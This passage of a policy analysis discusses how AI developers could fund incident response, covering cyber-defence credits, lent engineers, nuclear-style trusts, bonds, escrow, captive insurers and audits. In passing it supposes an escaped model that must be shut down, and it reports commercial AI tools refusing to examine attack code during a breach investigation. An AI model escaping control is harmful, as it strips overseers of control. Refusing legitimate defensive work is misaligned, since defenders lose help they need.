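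The deadline is ambitious because using $1 billion in six months means using about $5.5 million a day. That is a total of $500,000 for each of the 2,000 organisations and workspaces that already had approval to use Daybreak. OpenAI has not explained how it calculates the $1 billion or how much of it is training and support. Nearly all of the $1 billion is for preparedness, since the users would look for weaknesses before an attacker found them.

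OpenAI has also run a smaller program that is closer to incident response. After attacks on American water systems, it offered the affected states and utilities up to $1 million in free credits, Daybreak access and technical help. Teams used the help to check their code and develop repairs without interrupting water service. A developer could turn this kind of offer into a standing contingency fund by announcing in advance which events would release the credits.

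Britain's AI Biosecurity Lab will get £100 million of public money and £200 million of credits from companies including OpenAI and Anthropic, according to TechRadar's *The UK government wants to invest £100 million*. The credits cannot pay for salaries or laboratory equipment, so describing the lab as a £300 million project would be misleading.

A credit is a right to use a supplier's product up to a stated price. That price can differ from both what the credit costs the supplier and what it is worth to the user. Suppose a developer pledges $1 billion of credits at its list price. Users redeem 60% of them, and each dollar of use costs the developer 30 cents in electricity, chips and staff. The developer would spend $180 million. If users would have paid only half the list price for what they used, the pledge was worth $300 million to them. The percentages in this example are hypothetical,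 and a government comparing a pledge of credits with a cash budget should ask for the real ones.

The cost can be much higher when a developer is short of chips. It then cannot sell the computing time it gives to a water company, so the credit costs it nearly the full price. Free access may also bring in paying customers later, which would make part of the expense marketing, but the help would be no less useful to the water company.

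Credits also make the recipient dependent on the supplier, which decides what its models may do and when to replace them. This risk is greatest in an emergency that involves the supplier's own model. If OpenAI had to shut down an escaped model, defenders who relied on it would lose their tool when they most needed it. The British laboratory could reduce this risk by using several suppliers and keeping an open model on its own computers, as Hugging Face did when it investigated its breach.

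Expiry dates matter for the same reason. If a public body receives credits in September, they may have expired by the time it suffers an attack in April. Short deadlines suit preparedness because they push people to start testing now. For response, a government should negotiate credits that remain valid for years at a fixed price, with guaranteed capacity on the day it needs them.

### The defenders' case for access

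Many defenders would choose access to good models over a modest sum of cash. Frontier developers have largely restricted the advanced cyber capabilities of their strongest models, so a town with money might not be able to buy what it needs. Hugging Face had this problem when commercial AI tools refused to examine the attack code. America's federal cyber-defence agency also failed to get prompt access to Claude Mythos, despite its large budget.

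In August 2026, more than 100 technology and cybersecurity companies published an open letter asking frontier developers to provide responsible access and help with using it, especially for critical infrastructure. The companies warned of a "narrowing window" before AI-enabled attacks put public services at severe risk, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Pledges $1bn to Bring its AI Cybersecurity Tools to Essential Services*. OpenAI signed the letter a week before announcing its pledge, and some other signatories presumably sell security products. These companies have an interest in the conclusion, but the Hugging Face case suggests they are right about access.

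Small utilities lack more than access. Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* cautions that many of these organisations also need more workers who understand the physical systems they protect. Suppose a model finds 400 weaknesses in a water company's software, and the company's only engineer can fix one per working day. After six months, about 270 would remain, and a thief might steal the company's list of them.

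OpenAI's training and technical support should help with this. OpenAI is running a pilot with the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center, which supports thousands of American public bodies, to help an initial group of them check findings and organise repairs. A government could help most by paying for staff, which credits cannot cover.

### Engineers and shares

Anthropic set aside staff in August 2026, when it moved about 150 product engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy. They would cost about $52.5 million a year at the Institute for Progress's estimate of $350,000 per employee, though engineers at a frontier developer probably cost considerably more.

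Anthropic temporarily moved engineers from product work, much as vets are lent out to help with an outbreak. This is faster than recruiting because the engineers already know the company's systems. But the product teams still have customers, and their managers will want the engineers back. Anthropic keeps the benefit if the engineers build lasting defences before they return. If those defences need 50 people to run them, however, the company also needs 50 permanent posts in its preparedness budget.

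In March 2026, OpenAI's charitable parent, the OpenAI Foundation, promised at least $1 billion in grants over the next year, following an earlier pledge of $25 billion with no time frame, according to WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026). Only part of the $1 billion is for emergencies, as the grants will also support medical research and help with the effects of AI on jobs. Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation's $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026) describes an "AI resilience" programme that includes model safety and preparedness for biological threats. The foundation gave away only $7.6 million in 2024.

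Most of the OpenAI Foundation's wealth is its 26% stake in OpenAI, worth about $130 billion when the company restructured in 2025. A catastrophe caused by an OpenAI model would reduce the value of that stake just as people needed the money. Even after an 80% fall, the stake would be worth about $26 billion on paper, but the foundation might struggle to sell shares quickly during a crisis.

### Nuclear decommissioning trusts

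A developer that wanted to commit itself to setting aside emergency funds could copy the trusts that pay for dismantling American nuclear reactors. A closed reactor earns nothing, so its owner has a strong reason to delay dismantling it and may already be bankrupt. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission therefore requires owners to provide financial assurance for the work while the plant is still running, which many do by paying into a trust.

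The commission sets a minimum amount with a formula. For a large pressurised-water reactor, the most common type in the United States, the minimum is $105 million in 1986 prices, which the owner multiplies by

0.65 × *L* + 0.13 × *E* + 0.22 × *B*,

where *L*, *E* and *B* show how far the costs of labour, energy and burying radioactive waste have risen. If labour and energy cost three times as much as in 1986 and burial ten times as much, the multiplier is 4.54 and the minimum is about $477 million. The formula covers removing radioactivity from the site, so it leaves out other expenses such as storing spent fuel.

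Owners may normally assume that the trust will earn 2% a year above inflation. At that rate, saving $477 million over 40 years takes about $7.9 million a year in constant prices, compared with $11.9 million if the money earned nothing above inflation. Owners of operating reactors report the balance to the commission at least every two years and must make up any shortfall.

The trust must be separate from the owner's other assets and outside its administrative control. Owners without regulated electricity prices cannot invest the trust in their own securities. The OpenAI Foundation's portfolio would break a rule like that. An owner can withdraw 3% of the formula amount for planning and another 20% after the reactor has closed and the owner has filed its plans. It must submit a detailed cost estimate for the site before it spends more.

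If a nuclear plant's owner goes bankrupt, the Energy Policy Act of 2005 prevents money held for decommissioning from being used to pay other creditors until the Nuclear Regulatory Commission is satisfied that the work is complete. A trust that an AI developer set up voluntarily would have weaker protection. If the developer could take the money back, its creditors might be able to take it too, and a court can reverse some transfers that a company makes shortly before it fails. The trust would need an independent trustee, no right of withdrawal for the developer and, ideally, similar protection in law.

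An AI trust might start with a target of $250 million. Of this, $90 million would pay for a 180-day review at the daily cost of OpenAI's search through its records, $60 million for outside specialists, and $100 million for victims' initial costs. A regulator could adjust each part for changes in salaries and chip rental prices, as the nuclear formula does for its own costs, but would have to do so at least once a year.

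The nuclear model fits AI less well on timing, because a reactor owner has decades to save for an event it can predict, while an AI incident could happen in the first month. If the developer pays in $50 million a year for five years and has an incident after the second payment, the trust would be $150 million short. The trust therefore needs either the full amount at the start or a guarantee from someone else until it is fully funded.

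### Bonds, escrow and captive insurers

A surety bond can provide that guarantee. The developer pays a bonding company a yearly fee, and the bonding company promises to pay a government or trust if the developer fails to meet a stated obligation. Unlike an ordinary insurer, the bonding company can then claim the money back from the developer. After the first $50 million payment, the developer in the example would need a $200 million bond. At a 2% fee, the bond would cost $4 million that year, and the cost would fall as the trust grew.

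Bonding companies look closely at whether a customer can repay them, so they may demand collateral from a developer that is losing money. They may also cancel when the risk rises. The bond should therefore require notice of cancellation, and pay its full value into the trust if the developer has not replaced the bond before it ends.

In an escrow arrangement, a third party holds money or property and releases it when agreed conditions are met. Escrow suits narrow tasks. A developer could place $20 million in escrow for victims' initial costs, with instructions to pay within days of a confirmed intrusion. It could also deposit encrypted copies of its logs, so investigators would still have them if the company failed. The protection depends on the terms of the contract. If the money returns to the developer on a fixed date, it may no longer be available when an incident happens.

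A captive insurer is an insurance company owned by the business it insures. The developer pays premiums to its captive, which builds up reserves under the supervision of an insurance regulator and can buy cover from outside insurers. Setting up a captive may be easier than finding an ordinary insurer willing to price AI risk. But the loss stays within the same group of companies unless outsiders take some of it. If the captive lends its reserves back to the developer, as some regulators allow, both can run out of money at the same time.

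The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had considered setting aside investors' money as self-insurance and had discussed creating a captive insurer. The report concerned the cost of large lawsuits, which insurers were reluctant to cover in full, so it does not show that OpenAI planned a fund for containing or investigating an AI failure. Self-insurance is also a weak guarantee when the money is not held in a separate account. For example, several of the largest American coal companies had guaranteed the clean-up of their own mines before they went bankrupt in 2015 and 2016.

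| Device | Who holds the money | Best use for AI | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Segregated trust | An independent trustee | Containment, investigation and victims' first costs | Takes years to fill |
| Surety bond | The bonding company, until a claim | Covering the gap while a trust fills | May be unavailable to a risky developer |
| Escrow | A neutral third party | Fast payments and preserved records | Depends on the wording of one contract |
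| Captive insurer | The developer's own subsidiary | Building reserves where insurers will not sell cover | The loss may stay with the developer |

A developer should probably use a trust for the core of its response money and a bond until the trust is full. Neither would help Anthropic with the cost of a long pause, which could reach billions of dollars. A promise to keep a minimum amount of cash is more realistic for that, as long as somebody outside the company checks that the promise is kept.

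### What auditors would need to see

Outside checks on developers have expanded, but they mostly concern the models. In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would assess its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. Anthropic's policy calls for a third party to review about once a year whether the company followed its main procedures. Neither arrangement is an audit of money or chips, so an assessor can judge a monitoring system without knowing whether the company has the budget to run it next year.

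An auditor of these promises would need different records for each.

- For computing power, the auditor needs a written definition of the total and of what counts as safety work, then the chip-hours that each team requested, received and used. The refused requests matter most. A log of them would have shown within a quarter whether the Superalignment team was getting its share.
- For the cost of a pause, the developer should show its cash, its debts and the chip contracts it cannot cancel, with a forecast of how long it could stop training if revenue fell.
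- For credits, the auditor should compare the amount pledged with the amount redeemed, at both the list price and the supplier's cost, and ask recipients what they achieved with them.
- For staff, the developer should record who moved, what they stopped doing and when they went back.
- For a trust or bond, the auditor should get the balance directly from the trustee or bonding company and read the terms on withdrawal and cancellation.

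Some of this information is commercially sensitive, especially the number of chips and the terms of contracts. The auditor could publish percentages and a finding on whether the developer kept its promise, and give the underlying figures only to a regulator. The developer should also have to announce any change to a promise before the change takes effect, showing the old and new wording side by side. Anthropic already publishes a record of changes to its policy, though a new version can take effect on the day it is released. Ninety days' notice would give employees, customers and legislators time to object.
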